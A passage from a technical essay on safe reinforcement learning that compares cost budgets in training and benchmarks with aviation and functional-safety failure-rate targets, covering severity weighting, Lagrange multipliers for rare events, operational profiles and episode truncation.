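The constraint limits only the total number of events, so all of them could be crashes. The policy would then crash about 10,000 times as often as the table permits (1.0101 × 10⁻⁵ / 10⁻⁹).

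Training could well produce such a policy, because it uses the budget on the events that each bring the most reward. Suppose braking late saves the autopilot 1 tonne of fuel for each extra hard landing, and flying low over hills saves 1,000 tonnes for each extra crash. If reward measures fuel saved, the best policy uses its budget on flying low. The crashes reduce the total reward very little, since fewer than one flight hour in 90,000 ends in a crash.

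### Weights from the permitted rates

The team can instead make each event's cost the inverse of its permitted rate. Let Lᵢ be the limit for condition i and λᵢ the rate at which the policy causes it. A condition at its limit then contributes 1 to the expected cost per hour, so the budget for three conditions is 3:

λ₁/L₁ + λ₂/L₂ + λ₃/L₃ ≤ 3

None of the terms can be negative, so none can be greater than 3. The policy can therefore cause any one event at up to three times its limit, and it reaches that maximum only if it never causes the other two events.

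| Event on which the policy spends the whole budget | Excess over its limit if every event costs 1 | Excess with inverse weights |
|---|---|---|
| Hard landings | 1.01 times | 3 times |
| Dives | 101 times | 3 times |
| Crashes | 10,101 times | 3 times |

Only the ratios between the weights matter, so we can give a hard landing a weight of 1, which makes a dive 100 and a crash 10,000. The budget is then 3 × 10⁻⁵ per hour, or about 1.7 × 10⁻⁷ for a 20-second episode.

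No other weights give a better guarantee, provided the budget allows a policy that is exactly at all three limits. The shares of the budget that such a policy uses on the three conditions add up to at most 1, so at least one share is a third or less. A policy that uses the whole budget on that condition reaches at least three times the condition's limit.

A threefold excess would use up the FAA's whole tolerance for hazardous and catastrophic conditions, where a factor of three counts as "on the order of" the limit. It would exceed the tolerance for major conditions, where the FAA accepts only a factor of two. The FAA offers this tolerance to applicants whose calculated probability comes out slightly too high, so a policy that uses all of it in training leaves no margin for errors in the analysis. The excess also grows with the number of conditions. With 100 conditions and a budget of 100,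 the policy could cause one of them at 100 times its limit.

### How the weights trade one harm against another

Inverse weights treat one crash as equal to 100 dives or 10,000 hard landings. A policy that prevents 10,000 hard landings is therefore allowed one more crash. The aviation table doesn't allow this exchange, because an aircraft that never lands hard must still meet the 10⁻⁹ target for crashes.

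The exchange rate also reflects actual harm poorly. In safety assessments, the FAA counts two or more deaths as "multiple fatalities", which makes the condition catastrophic. The second death therefore multiplies an event's cost by 100, while further deaths add nothing. If the team wanted the total to measure harm, it could make cost proportional to the number of deaths. A crash that killed 300 people would then have 300 times the cost of a dive that killed one. A budget with those weights would limit expected deaths, but the weights would match the table only where harm happened to be inversely proportional to the permitted rate.

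The problem is clearer with minor conditions, which have a target rate of 10⁻³ per hour. Weighting by the inverse of the rate gives each one a millionth of the weight of a crash. The FAA's examples of minor effects include the extra work of a routine change of flight plan, and a cost function that accepts a crash to avoid a million of those is hard to defend. It seems better to leave minor events out of the constraint and discourage them through the reward.

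### A separate budget for each class

The team can instead give each class its own cost function and budget. For 20 seconds of ordinary flight, the budgets in the example are 5.6 × 10⁻⁸ for hard landings, 5.6 × 10⁻¹⁰ for dives and 5.6 × 10⁻¹² for crashes. Reducing hard landings then doesn't allow more crashes. Conditions in the same class still share a budget unless each has its own.

Separate budgets for each severity preserve the table's numeric limits but omit the rules that accompany them. Some catastrophes require two failures, one of which may stay hidden for more than one flight. EASA caps the total probability of the hidden failures that combine with any one visible failure at 1 in 1,000. Suppose a hidden failure has a probability of 1 in 100 and the visible failure happens 10⁻⁸ times per hour. Together they cause 10⁻¹⁰ catastrophes per hour, so the design meets the limit for catastrophes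 but breaks the rule on hidden failures.

It can also be impossible to meet several budgets at once. Suppose a combination of sensor faults pitches the aircraft up once in 40,000 flight hours. The controller can push the nose down sharply, which kills someone without a seat belt in 1 case in 100, or gently, which ends in a stall and a crash in 1 case in 10,000. The sharp response causes 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ hazardous events per hour, against a limit of 10⁻⁷, and the gentle one causes 2.5 × 10⁻⁹ crashes per hour, against a limit of 10⁻⁹. Choosing between them at random can't meet both limits, because the controller could use each response in at most 40% of cases, which leaves 20% uncovered.

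Either response would pass under the weighted total, since 2.5 is less than 3. Failing to find a policy is more useful to a safety engineer, because it shows that the aircraft needs better sensors or an earlier warning. But a training program may not report the problem clearly. Its multipliers may keep rising while the policy gets worse at everything else.

### Multipliers for very rare events

With the Lagrangian method, each budget has its own multiplier. Adjusting the multiplier in proportion to the gap between cost and budget works poorly for a budget as small as the one for crashes. If the training program updates the multipliers after every 1,000 episodes and one of those episodes ends in a crash, the measured cost is 0.001, about 180 million times the budget. The crash multiplier rises sharply, and it then takes about 180 million updates without a crash to bring it back down.

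Before the first crash, the measured cost is zero, so a multiplier that starts at zero stays there and crashes carry no weight in training. In *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning*, Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker (2024) mention that one widely used Lagrangian algorithm trains less robustly when violations are infrequent. They started the multipliers at 0 or 0.001 in their own experiments.

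The weighted total has nearly the same difficulty. One crash in 1,000 episodes gives a measured cost of 10, about 60 million times the budget of 1.7 × 10⁻⁷. In either case the team would probably have to train on a more frequent precursor, such as flying too close to a hill, and estimate how often that leads to a crash.

### Testing the rarest class

Showing with 98% confidence that the crash rate is within its limit takes about 3.9 billion flight hours without a crash. Showing the same for the weighted total takes about 1.3 billion hours without any event, because the test has to rule out the possibility that crashes alone use up the whole budget. This is a third as many hours because the weighted total allows up to three times the crash limit. If every event costs 1, about 390,000 hours without an event are enough, but only because the test does not distinguish crashes from hard landings.

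Strict limits cause even more difficulty for algorithms that are guaranteed to stay within every budget while they learn. In *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Shu and colleagues (2026) prove such a guarantee for problems with several constraints, each with its own threshold. With high probability, every policy the algorithm runs has expected costs within all the thresholds. They call this "zero constraint violation", although individual episodes may still exceed a threshold. The guarantee requires that at least one policy meets every constraint with a margin. In the basic version, the team must already know such a policy and its expected costs. For driving, Li, Shu and colleagues suggest a cautious rule-based controller.

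If the team knows a safe policy but not its costs, the algorithm runs that policy until the measured costs are far enough below the thresholds. Suppose an episode costs at most 1, charged at its last step, and the safe policy never incurs any cost at all. For a threshold τ, the stopping rule then requires

t ≥ 4.5 × ln(4nT/δ) / τ²

episodes, where n is the number of constraints, T the total number of episodes and δ the permitted probability that the guarantee fails. With three constraints and δ = 0.02, that is about 7 × 10¹⁶ episodes for hard landings and 10²⁵ for crashes. A simple count of crash-free episodes would need only 7 × 10¹¹ to support the crash budget.

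The rule requires so much data because it allows for any cost between 0 and 1. Rare yes-or-no events vary much less, so a rule designed for them could stop far sooner. The number of constraints, n, hardly matters because it appears only inside the logarithm. Adding a class therefore requires little extra data unless its threshold is very small.

The smallest threshold also restricts exploration. At the start, Li and colleagues allow for an untested policy that could incur the maximum cost every time, so their algorithm nearly always runs the safe policy instead. With the crash budget, it would try the untested policy in about one in 180 billion episodes.

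### Two drones in a tunnel

In *Iterative Reachability Estimation for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Ganai, Gong and colleagues tested a method that ranks constraints instead of weighting them. Two simulated drones had to fly through a tunnel one at a time. The two hard constraints were to avoid hitting the walls and to stay more than 0.5 metres apart. A soft constraint was to stay within 0.8 metres of each other for communication. The researchers ranked avoiding the walls above keeping the drones apart, because hitting a wall might do more damage than breaching a deliberately cautious separation limit.

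In the plotted flight, both drones reached their goals without touching a wall and kept to the hard constraints at almost every step. They broke the soft constraint in the middle of the flight, when one drone had to wait for the other. Under three other methods, including a standard Lagrangian one, the drones hit the wall and often broke the distance limits.

Plotted flights like these can show that a policy handles a conflict sensibly, but not that it meets a limit of 10⁻⁵, let alone 10⁻⁹. Ranking also differs from the aviation table. In the example of the aircraft that pitches up, ranking would lead to the sharp response every time. This would prevent the crashes, but the dives would kill people 2.5 times as often as the table permits.

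### Measuring how long violations last

Eckel and colleagues object to cumulative cost because it treats rare severe events and frequent mild ones alike. They propose measuring safety during training by the expected maximum consecutive cost steps (EMCC). For each episode, they divide the length of the longest unbroken run of steps with a cost by the length of the episode. They keep the highest value in each batch of episodes and average these batch maxima over a third of the training period. In a variant, they average only the highest of the batch maxima to focus on the riskiest behaviour.

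"Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement Learning" compares five algorithms on seven simulated tasks, with three training runs each. Four of the tasks use Circle2D, a simple environment in which an agent earns more reward the closer it gets to the centre of a circle. Each step in the forbidden part of the circle costs 1, an episode lasts at most 50 steps, and the budget is 5. On the hardest version, the algorithms CPO and WCSAC both spent 11% of their training steps in violation. The paper also reports expected maximum consecutive cost steps (EMCC), a measure of how long the worst violations last. In the last third of training, EMCC was 0.20 for CPO and 0.50 for WCSAC, so WCSAC's worst violations lasted much longer, which the average cost did not show.

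But a low EMCC does not show that a policy is safe. After training, CPO's policies had an average cost of 8.28 per episode, well over the budget, while WCSAC's had 0.01. TRPO-Lag had the lowest EMCC in the last third, 0.19, but its policies went straight through the forbidden area and incurred a cost of 9 every time. Eckel and colleagues recognise this and advise reading EMCC together with the cost curve.

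EMCC also measures duration, which is only one kind of severity. A crash in the last of 50 steps gives a value of 0.02, while brushing the edge of the zone for 10 steps gives 0.2, even though the crash is more severe by the aviation table. The measure is better suited to harm that builds up with exposure, as when a robot holds its gripper too close to something hot. Even there, a designer who knows how the damage grows could include that growth directly in the cost function.

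### When one total is enough

A single total is easier to train with because the program needs only one cost estimate and one multiplier, and there are no separate budgets to conflict. A sum also gives the program more to learn from than some alternatives. Ganai and colleagues compared summed cost with a constraint on the worst single violation in an episode. If a policy gets safer everywhere except at its worst moment, the worst violation doesn't change, so the training signal doesn't reflect the improvement. In their experiments, a version of the worst-violation method incurred very high total costs. This is a good argument for summing cost over time, but it doesn't settle how to combine different severities.

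A team can make the weighted total safe by lowering the budget. With inverse weights and a budget of 1 instead of 3, each term in the sum is at most 1, so no condition can exceed its limit. However, the policy can no longer reach all three limits at once. For three conditions, this seems a reasonable tradeoff for simpler training, but with 100 conditions, a policy that spread its risk evenly would have to keep each one to a hundredth of its limit.

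The loss is also small when one severity dominates. Suppose hard landings and dives stay at or below 1% of their limits whatever the policy does, because the landing gear and a separate limit on pitch prevent most of them. A budget of 1.02 then allows every policy that meets the limits, and lets crashes exceed their limit by at most 2%. A slow warehouse robot that can bruise people but not seriously injure them is a simpler case, because it has only one severity class to limit.

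One class can stand for the rest if severe and mild events occur in a stable ratio, but training can change that ratio even if it holds for existing aircraft. If there were always at least 10,000 hard landings for every crash, keeping hard landings within 10⁻⁵ per hour would keep crashes within 10⁻⁹ per hour. But if only hard landings carry a cost, a policy that learns to land gently and fly low over hills will have a falling cost while its risk of crashing rises. A team that trains with one total should therefore still count each class separately when it tests the policy.

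## Over which episodes the expected cost is taken

Even with a separate budget for each severity, a policy can meet every budget in training and exceed every limit in service, because the simulator's episodes may differ from the real ones. An expected cost is an average over episodes, so it belongs to a policy together with a distribution of episodes. If ρ(s) is the probability that an episode starts in situation s, and C(s) is the policy's expected cost from there, then

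expected cost = Σ ρ(s) × C(s)

Training changes C(s), but the simulator's designer chooses ρ(s), often in a few lines of code that place the robot and obstacles at each reset. We therefore call ρ(s) the reset distribution. A failure-rate target also presupposes a distribution, that of the situations the machine encounters in use.

### The operational profile

Software engineers call that distribution the operational profile, a notion that goes back to a 1993 paper by John Musa. Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, uses it to write down a simplified probability of failure on demand. Fix the software's configuration and the state to which it resets before each demand. Let P(x) be the probability that the next demand is x, and let O(x) be 1 if the software fails dangerously on x and 0 otherwise. Then

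probability of failure on demand = Σ P(x) × O(x)

The same program can therefore have different failure probabilities in different places, as with the warehouse robot and its pallets. The sum has the same form as the expected cost, with P in place of ρ. In general, a converted budget is equivalent to the target only if the reset distribution matches the operational profile.

Designers often have good reasons to train on a different mix of episodes from the one the system will meet in operation. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021) point out in *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers* that developers normally collect balanced training data, because they want good performance on every category and may not know how people will use the product. In reinforcement learning, a balanced mix also gives the policy more practice on rare events, such as the pipe breaks in the reactor example.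 The difference causes a problem only if someone treats the training cost as a failure rate.

### The same policy in more rain

Suppose a driving policy fails with probability 10⁻⁷ in an ordinary episode and 10⁻⁴ in heavy rain. If 1% of episodes have heavy rain, the mean is

0.99 × 10⁻⁷ + 0.01 × 10⁻⁴ ≈ 1.1 × 10⁻⁶

| Episodes with heavy rain | Mean failure probability | Share of failures that happen in rain |
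|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 × 10⁻⁷ | 0% |
| 1% | 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ | 91% |
| 5% | 5.1 × 10⁻⁶ | 98% |
| 50% | 5.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 99.9% |

If a manufacturer moves the car from a city with 1% rain to one with 5%, the same policy fails 4.6 times as often. A team with no rain in its simulator would correctly report 10⁻⁷ for that simulator, and a team that simulates rain half the time would correctly report a figure 500 times higher for its own.

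*Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* (2026), a paper on the governance of robots, gives a milder hypothetical example. A robot fleet meets four kinds of situation and succeeds in 98%, 95%, 86% and 94% of them. When the share of the third kind rises from 5% to 20%, mostly at the expense of the first, average success falls from 96.2% to 94.25%, below a service requirement of 95%. The paper measures the change in the mix as half the sum of the absolute changes in the shares, which is 0.20 here, and warns that this does not measure risk. Going from 1% to 5% rain is a change of only 0.04 but multiplies failures by 4.6, while the robots' failures rise by about half.

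The profile matters more when the policy's performance varies more between kinds of episode. For example, according to Zhao, the language model GPT-4o scored 90.9% on one reading-comprehension test set and 55.2% on another. A user whose questions resembled the first set 80% of the time and the second set 20% of the time would get about 84% right answers, and a user with the opposite mix would get about 62%. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5's reliability stayed fairly stable as the assumed mix changed.

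### Reweighting

A team that knows both distributions can correct for the difference. Multiplying and dividing each term by its training frequency gives

Σ p_use(s) × C(s) = Σ p_train(s) × w(s) × C(s), where w(s) = p_use(s) / p_train(s)

If it rains in half the simulated episodes but 5% of the real ones, a failure in rain has a weight of 0.1 and any other failure has a weight of 1.9. The weighted mean is 5.1 × 10⁻⁶, which is the correct figure for the road. As with the pump failures and pipe breaks, the team can build these weights into the cost function.

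Often the team can't give every ratio but can argue that none exceeds some number κ (unrelated to the κ in the bound for discounted cost). Since costs are never negative,

expected cost in use ≤ κ × expected cost in training

and a training budget of d/κ guarantees a budget of d in use. With 1% rain in the simulator and 5% on the road, κ is 5 and the bound is 5.5 × 10⁻⁶. That is only slightly above the true value, because nearly all failures happen in the situation with the largest ratio. With 50% rain in the simulator, κ is 1.9, but the bound is about 19 times the true value, because the simulator has far too much of the weather in which the policy fails.

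This works well for conditions that stay fixed through an episode, such as weather or payload, but badly for events that unfold step by step, because the ratios multiply. If the real probability of what happens next is at most 1.01 times the simulated one at every step, κ can reach 1.01¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 21,000, over 1,000 steps. Hardly any real episode would have the maximum ratio at every step, but the bound has to allow for it. κ is therefore of little use to a team that is unsure how pedestrians move from one moment to the next.

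### Situations that the simulator never produces

If the simulator never produces heavy rain, p_train is zero, the ratio is infinite and no κ exists. A simulated cost of 10⁻⁷ is then compatible with any failure probability in heavy rain. If 5% of episodes on the road have heavy rain, the true mean cost could be anything from about 10⁻⁷ to just over 0.05.

As with unlisted initiating events, the only general upper bound on the expected cost from unsampled situations comes from assuming that the policy always fails in them. Under that assumption, they add less than 10⁻⁷ to the expected cost only if they make up fewer than one in 10 million real episodes.

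A simulator can include every relevant condition and still produce some combinations too rarely. *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* describes a robot that meets a wheelchair user in a crowded corridor at night on a wet floor, and notes that 100,000 runs in empty daytime corridors do not cover this case. If a simulator included each of the four conditions independently in 1% of episodes, all four would occur together once in 100 million episodes. In a real hospital, they tend to occur together on a wet winter evening. If the real frequency is one in 10,000, it is 10,000 times the simulated frequency, so κ is 10,000.

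Including each category of episode at the right frequency isn't enough either, because the variants within a category also have to occur at the right frequencies. For example, a simulator could have heavy rain in exactly 5% of its episodes, which is the correct share, but only on new asphalt. Zhao distinguishes how often a demand occurs from how often each variant of it occurs, and cites a study in which changing a prompt's format without changing its meaning altered a language model's accuracy by up to 76 percentage points.

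### Reliability models built on a profile

Zhao and colleagues made the operational profile part of a reliability model for classifiers, programs that assign each input to a class. They divide the space of inputs into small cells and estimate each cell's error probability λᵢ, for instance by testing random inputs from it. They then weight it by the cell's share of use, Opᵢ:

λ = Σ Opᵢ × λᵢ

The result is the probability of misclassifying the next random input. Each cell must be small enough for a single answer to be correct throughout, so its size is based on the smallest distance between data points of different classes. Kernel density estimation estimates the shares by replacing each recorded data point with a smooth bump and adding up the bumps.

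| Data | Mean error, all cells equal | Mean error, weighted by profile |
|---|---|---|
| Points on a square | 0.0030 | 0.0049 |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 0.107 | 0.037 |
| CIFAR10 (small photographs) | 0.238 | 0.234 |

For the points on a square, weighting raised the error by 64%, because the mistakes lay near the boundary between the classes, where the data were densest. For the digits, weighting cut the error by about two-thirds. A flat profile can therefore be too optimistic or too pessimistic.

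One of the figures Zhao and colleagues report for the points looks wrong. They give a variance of 0.000004 and a 97.5% upper confidence bound of 0.004899, but their formula gives a bound of about 0.0088 for that variance. The published bound is right only if the column labelled as variance holds standard deviations.

For a safety target, the treatment of empty cells is more worrying. Where a cell contains no data, Zhao and colleagues decide the correct answer by a vote among the classifier's own predictions, so a classifier that is consistently wrong there gets a perfect score. They admit that this is a strong assumption if the classifier performs very badly in some regions. Images also produce too many cells to test, so they tested only those ranked highest in the profile. They suggest continuing until the tested cells cover, say, 99% of use and, to be cautious, counting the rest as always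 wrong, which by itself would add 0.01 to the estimate.

Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, extended the model by drawing a random sample of cells and weighting the results by the profile. They also tried it on a simulated underwater vehicle that inspects equipment and docks itself. They collected training images in one simulated pool and ran the missions in a smaller tank, with random noise that made each mission different. They applied the model to images from many of these missions, which represent the vehicle's use much better than the training images would.

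Newer work allows for doubt about the profile itself. Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *More Agents, More Reliable?*, give each category a range. If mₖ of M logged demands fall into category k, its expected share lies between

mₖ / (M + s) and (mₖ + s) / (M + s)

where s sets the weight of prior opinion. With s = 2 and a log of 1,000 episodes without heavy rain, the range is 0 to 0.2%, so rain stays in the calculation even though nobody has logged any. With 10 rainy episodes the range is 1.0% to 1.2%. This is too narrow to serve as a confidence interval, since a place with 1.5% rain could quite plausibly produce only 10 rainy episodes in 1,000. The range covers the choice of prior and leaves out luck in sampling.

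Their test case was a set of three language models that read hazard statements from pages about chemicals and vote on the answer. They assumed that 20% of the substances would have a single hazard statement. Letting that share vary from 5% to 35% increased the width of the range for the system's failure probability from 0.026 to 0.038, so uncertainty about the models mattered more than uncertainty about use. For the driving policy, uncertainty about use would matter more, because its failure probability is 1,000 times higher in rain and a change of a few percentage points in the share of rainy episodes would affect the result more than anything else.

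Other reliability measures leave out the profile. *Approach to Define the Reliability of Safety-Related Machine Learning Based Functions*, by Si, Krini and colleagues, rates a pedestrian detector by its precision, recall and positional accuracy on a validation dataset, separately for different distances. These scores are a sensible way to compare detectors, but calculating a failure rate from them would still require finding out how often pedestrians appear at each distance and in what conditions.

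### Exposure to driving scenarios

For driving, researchers can measure exposure as the number of times per hour that a car meets a scenario. de Gelder, Elrofai and colleagues (2021), in *Risk Quantification for Automated Driving Systems in Real-World Driving Scenarios*, counted scenarios in 63 hours of driving by 20 drivers on a 50-kilometre route. They simulated an adaptive cruise control with a human driver as backup and multiplied each exposure by the probability of at least a moderate injury. (The probability for cut-ins and slower vehicles in this table comes from dividing their risk by their exposure.)

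| Scenario | Exposure per hour | Injury probability per scenario | Risk per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| The vehicle ahead brakes | 20.6 | 2.8 × 10⁻⁷ | 5.7 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Another vehicle cuts in | 4.71 | 3.7 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.75 × 10⁻⁵ |
| The car approaches a slower vehicle | 4.62 | 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 7.7 × 10⁻¹⁰ |

Cut-ins are less than a quarter as common as braking but carry three times the risk. If a simulator drew the three scenarios equally often, the expected cost would be 1.3 × 10⁻⁶ injuries per episode, compared with 7.8 × 10⁻⁷ when they are weighted by exposure.

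Most simulated scenarios end harmlessly, so de Gelder and colleagues sampled the dangerous ones more often. They ran 10,000 ordinary simulations, took the 200 that came closest to a collision and built a new sampling distribution around them. They weighted each new result by the ratio of the original probability density to the new one. The estimate is unbiased only if the new distribution can produce every scenario that could end in a collision. They met this condition by building the distribution from bell-shaped curves, which never reach zero. But the original density came from 63 hours on one route in daytime and good weather, and reweighting can't add conditions missing from those hours.

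They also simulated conditions that make a scenario more dangerous. When they limited the car's braking to 3 m/s², as on a slippery road, the risk from a braking vehicle ahead rose about 50-fold. That figure assumes the road is always slippery. If it is slippery 2% of the time, the average risk roughly doubles, provided vehicles ahead brake no more often on slippery roads than on dry ones. De Gelder and colleagues warn that this kind of independence may be hard to justify.

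The exposure counts did not fit a constant hourly rate, which de Gelder and colleagues attribute to factors such as the road, the driver and the time of day. The average of 4.71 cut-ins an hour applies to that route and those drivers, and a motorway commuter may meet far more.

### What happens outside the episode

A simulator typically starts each episode with a clean camera, cool motors and good brakes, but in service, wear and dirt carry over from one episode to the next. *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* calculates that a robot performing as designed must stay 1.90 metres from a person to be able to stop in time. If its reaction slows by 60 milliseconds, its braking weakens from 2.0 to 1.2 m/s² and its sensor uncertainty grows by 10 centimetres, it needs 2.86 metres. A robot that still brakes for people at 2 metres would then brake too late. PFDavg accounts for hidden deterioration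 because it averages over the whole time between proof tests, but an expected cost does so only if the designer draws starting states from the whole service interval.

A time limit on simulated episodes excludes any accident that happens after the cut-off, even if the decision that caused it came earlier. This affects slow accidents, such as a leak that takes days to drain a tank, and some quicker ones. Suppose unsafe decisions occur at a steady rate and each leads to a crash D seconds later. An episode of T seconds then includes only the crashes caused by decisions in its first T − D seconds, so the true crash rate is T/(T − D) times the simulated rate. For 20-second episodes, the true rate is 11% higher than the simulated rate if the delay is 2 seconds, and four times as high if the delay is 15 seconds. If the policy can infer how much time is left, it also has no incentive to avoid harm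 that occurs after the cut-off. The team can let each episode run until the danger has passed, or add an estimate of the future cost at the cut-off.

When an operator takes over, the episode ends and no one learns what the policy would have done. *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* therefore gives a range: if k of n episodes end in harm and m end in an intervention, the share that would have ended in harm without interventions lies between k/n and (k + m)/n. With 12 interventions and no harm in 500 episodes, that is 0 to 0.024. Even one intervention and no harm in a million episodes gives a range of 0 to 10⁻⁶, which is too wide to show whether the policy meets a budget of 5.6 × 10⁻¹⁰.

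In service, the end of one episode also affects where the next begins, whereas a simulator usually draws each starting state independently. Suppose a warehouse robot fails with probability 10⁻⁹ when it starts from its parking bay and 10⁻⁶ when it starts in the middle of an aisle. If every simulated episode starts in the bay, the expected cost is 10⁻⁹. If one real task in ten leaves the robot in an aisle, where the next task begins, the expected cost in service is about 10⁻⁷. Handing control to a person raises a similar difficulty, because a crash 3 seconds after the handover may not be counted in any episode. For a customer-support model, Zhao requires the specification to state how to classify conversations that end in escalation or at a turn limit, and which information carries over to the next conversation. A robot's specification needs equivalent rules for how its episodes end and what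 carries over between them.

The policy may also change which situations it meets, as the one that caused extra pump losses did, and *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes that this can happen even when the environment's underlying rules stay fixed. The expected cost already accounts for this within an episode, because it averages over what the current policy does, but it misses the effect of choices made before the episode starts. Suppose a delivery robot can take a covered passage or an open street, and each simulated episode begins after it has chosen. The designer fixes the share of episodes in the rain at, say, 1%. If a retrained policy prefers the street because it is faster, the share in deployment may rise to 5%, but the simulated cost will not reflect the increase. Starting the episode before the robot chooses its route includes this effect in the average. Reweighting with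 old logs does not, because they record the situations that the old policy met.

### Whether anyone can know the profile

One could object that nobody can know the operational profile of a public road accurately enough for these targets. Zhao and colleagues say that building an accurate profile for complex inputs is one of the unsolved difficulties of their method. De Gelder and colleagues leave open how many scenario categories an assessment needs, and regard an existing list of 67 as a possible starting point. If a team knows only that the real and simulated mixes of situations differ by δ, defined as half the sum of the absolute differences in each situation's share, the failure probability can differ by as much as δ. At a target of 10⁻⁷, the two mixes would have to agree to one part in 10 million.

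That is the worst case, where the policy always fails in the situations the simulator underrepresents. If the team knows the failure probabilities, a rough profile is enough. Misjudging the share of heavy rain by a factor of two changes the mean by about a factor of two, which is small compared with the factor of ten between adjacent SILs. The objection is strongest for situations missing from the list.

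A team can learn part of the operational profile, the mix of situations the system meets, by monitoring the system in use. For example, it can record how often it rains without waiting for a failure. Zhao and colleagues suggest estimating the profile from incoming data, which need no labels, while the system runs, and adding a detector for sudden changes. *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* recommends comparing the observed mix with the mix assumed at release. If the fleet is operating in a kind of situation for which there is no evidence, the team has to review whether it should continue. But a log records only the differences that someone has set it up to record. In one of the paper's examples, a cleaning contractor changes products and the floor gradually loses grip, which shows up only if someone measures friction.

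The other reply is to restrict where the policy operates. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) treats the specified domain as "part of the claim itself", so a claim about one set of roads and weather needs further evidence before it covers another. Within such a domain, the team can also require the failure probability to stay below the target in every listed situation. The policy then meets the target however often each situation occurs. To satisfy this requirement, the driving policy would have to become 1,000 times safer in heavy rain or stay out of it.

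The car can avoid driving in heavy rain only if it recognises it. Suppose 5% of episodes have heavy rain and the car declines 99% of them. The mean cost over the remaining episodes is about 1.5 × 10⁻⁷, compared with 5.1 × 10⁻⁶ if the car declines none. This assumes that the rain has started before the car sets off. If it starts during the trip, the car still has to reach a safe place to stop, and the mean has to include those episodes too.

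## How far benchmark budgets lie from failure-rate targets

Researchers use benchmarks, which are shared sets of simulated tasks with common scoring rules, to compare algorithms that train a policy to meet a cost budget. The usual benchmark budget is 25 units of cost per episode. A target of 10⁻⁷ failures per hour gives a budget of 5.6 × 10⁻¹⁰ for a 20-second episode, which is 45 billion times smaller. Part of that difference is real, but much of it arises because the two budgets limit different things.

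### What incurs a cost

OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019) gave researchers a standard way to compare algorithms that learn under safety constraints. *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, by Ray, Achiam and Amodei, describes tasks in which a simulated robot drives to a goal, presses a button or pushes a box while avoiding fragile vases, fixed pillars, moving objects and "hazards". The hazards are circles on the ground that the robot can drive through.

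In Ray and colleagues' experiments, any step with an unsafe interaction costs 1 and every other step costs 0. A collision with a moving object therefore costs as much as nudging a vase, so the cost does not reflect severity. Safety Gym has no built-in budget because Ray and colleagues think the system's designer should choose the threshold.

In practice, researchers settled on 25 per episode, usually with episodes of 1,000 steps. Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Safety-Gymnasium*, use that limit in a successor to Safety Gym with more robots and new tasks, such as running without breaking a speed limit. Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026), in *CRAX*, keep it in a much faster benchmark that runs on graphics processors. They also give the duration of each robot's control step, so the budget converts directly into an hourly rate:

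| CRAX task | What incurs a cost | Steps per episode | Length of a full episode | Permitted cost per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach (robot arm) | Part of the arm crosses a marked patch | 200 | 4 seconds | 22,500 |
| Goal (point robot) | The robot is in a marked circle or touches a solid obstacle | 1,000 | 8 seconds | 11,250 |
| Height (humanoid) | The robot rises above a height limit | 1,000 | 15 seconds | 6,000 |
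| Lift (six-legged robot) | A restricted foot touches the floor | 500 | 25 seconds | 3,600 |
| Velocity (humanoid) | The robot exceeds a speed limit | 2,000 | 30 seconds | 3,000 |

The same budget of 25 allows the arm 7.5 times as much cost per hour as the running humanoid. This difference comes entirely from the length of the episodes, not from the hazards.

### Steps in a zone and injuries

If each unsafe step costs 1, a budget of 25 per 1,000-step episode permits 4,500 unsafe steps an hour at 50 decisions a second, and 11,250 at the point robot's 125 decisions a second. These rates are about 45 billion and 110 billion times a failure-rate target of 10⁻⁷ per hour. The second ratio is more than double the first, even though in both cases the robot may spend 2.5% of its time in forbidden areas, or 90 seconds an hour.

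The ratio would measure the gap only if every step in a zone injured someone. Suppose instead that the 90 seconds consist of 90 visits of one second each. Someone is in the zone on 1 visit in 100, the robot hits that person 1 time in 100, and 1 collision in 100 causes an injury. The robot then injures people at a rate of

90 × 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 9 × 10⁻⁵ per hour

which is 900 times the target. That is still far too high, but a long way from 45 billion times.

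The benchmarks provide no basis for choosing these probabilities. On the easiest level of CRAX's Goal task, the hazards are all circles that the robot can pass through. In the Lift task, the robot incurs a cost for putting a foot down, which wouldn't injure anyone. These costs test whether an algorithm can follow a restriction, which doesn't have to involve danger.

Road traffic gives a better idea of what the targets mean. Converting a driverless fleet's crash rate per kilometre to a rate per hour requires an average speed. If a fleet has one serious crash every 50 million kilometres and averages 25 km/h in city traffic, it has one crash every 2 million hours, or 5 × 10⁻⁷ per hour. At 50 km/h, the rate would be 10⁻⁶ per hour. A wrong guess about speed could therefore double or halve the result, which is a small error compared with the uncertainty about what a benchmark's cost represents.

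### The costs that trained policies reach

Many algorithms have difficulty meeting even a budget of 25. Ji and colleagues tested eight constrained algorithms on 20 navigation tasks, along with PPO, a standard algorithm that ignores cost. PPO's costs were between 1.3 and 33 times the limit. The most reliable constrained algorithm was PPO-Lag, which adds a Lagrange multiplier to PPO, but it exceeded the limit on 6 of the 20 tasks. Each of the others exceeded it on at least 9. On one task, in which a model racing car has to press buttons, all eight exceeded the limit, by 19% to 423%.

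On the speed-limit tasks, the constrained algorithm PPO-Lag still reduced cost by 98% compared with PPO, but it earned 45% less reward.

Some of the tabulated costs are 0.00, but the table gives costs as rounded multiples of the limit, so the true average could be as high as 0.125 cost units per episode, over 200 million times the converted budget. A cost of 0.00 can also mean that the robot hardly did anything. On a task where a four-legged robot walks to a goal, the three algorithms with a cost of 0.00 earned at most 5% of PPO's reward.

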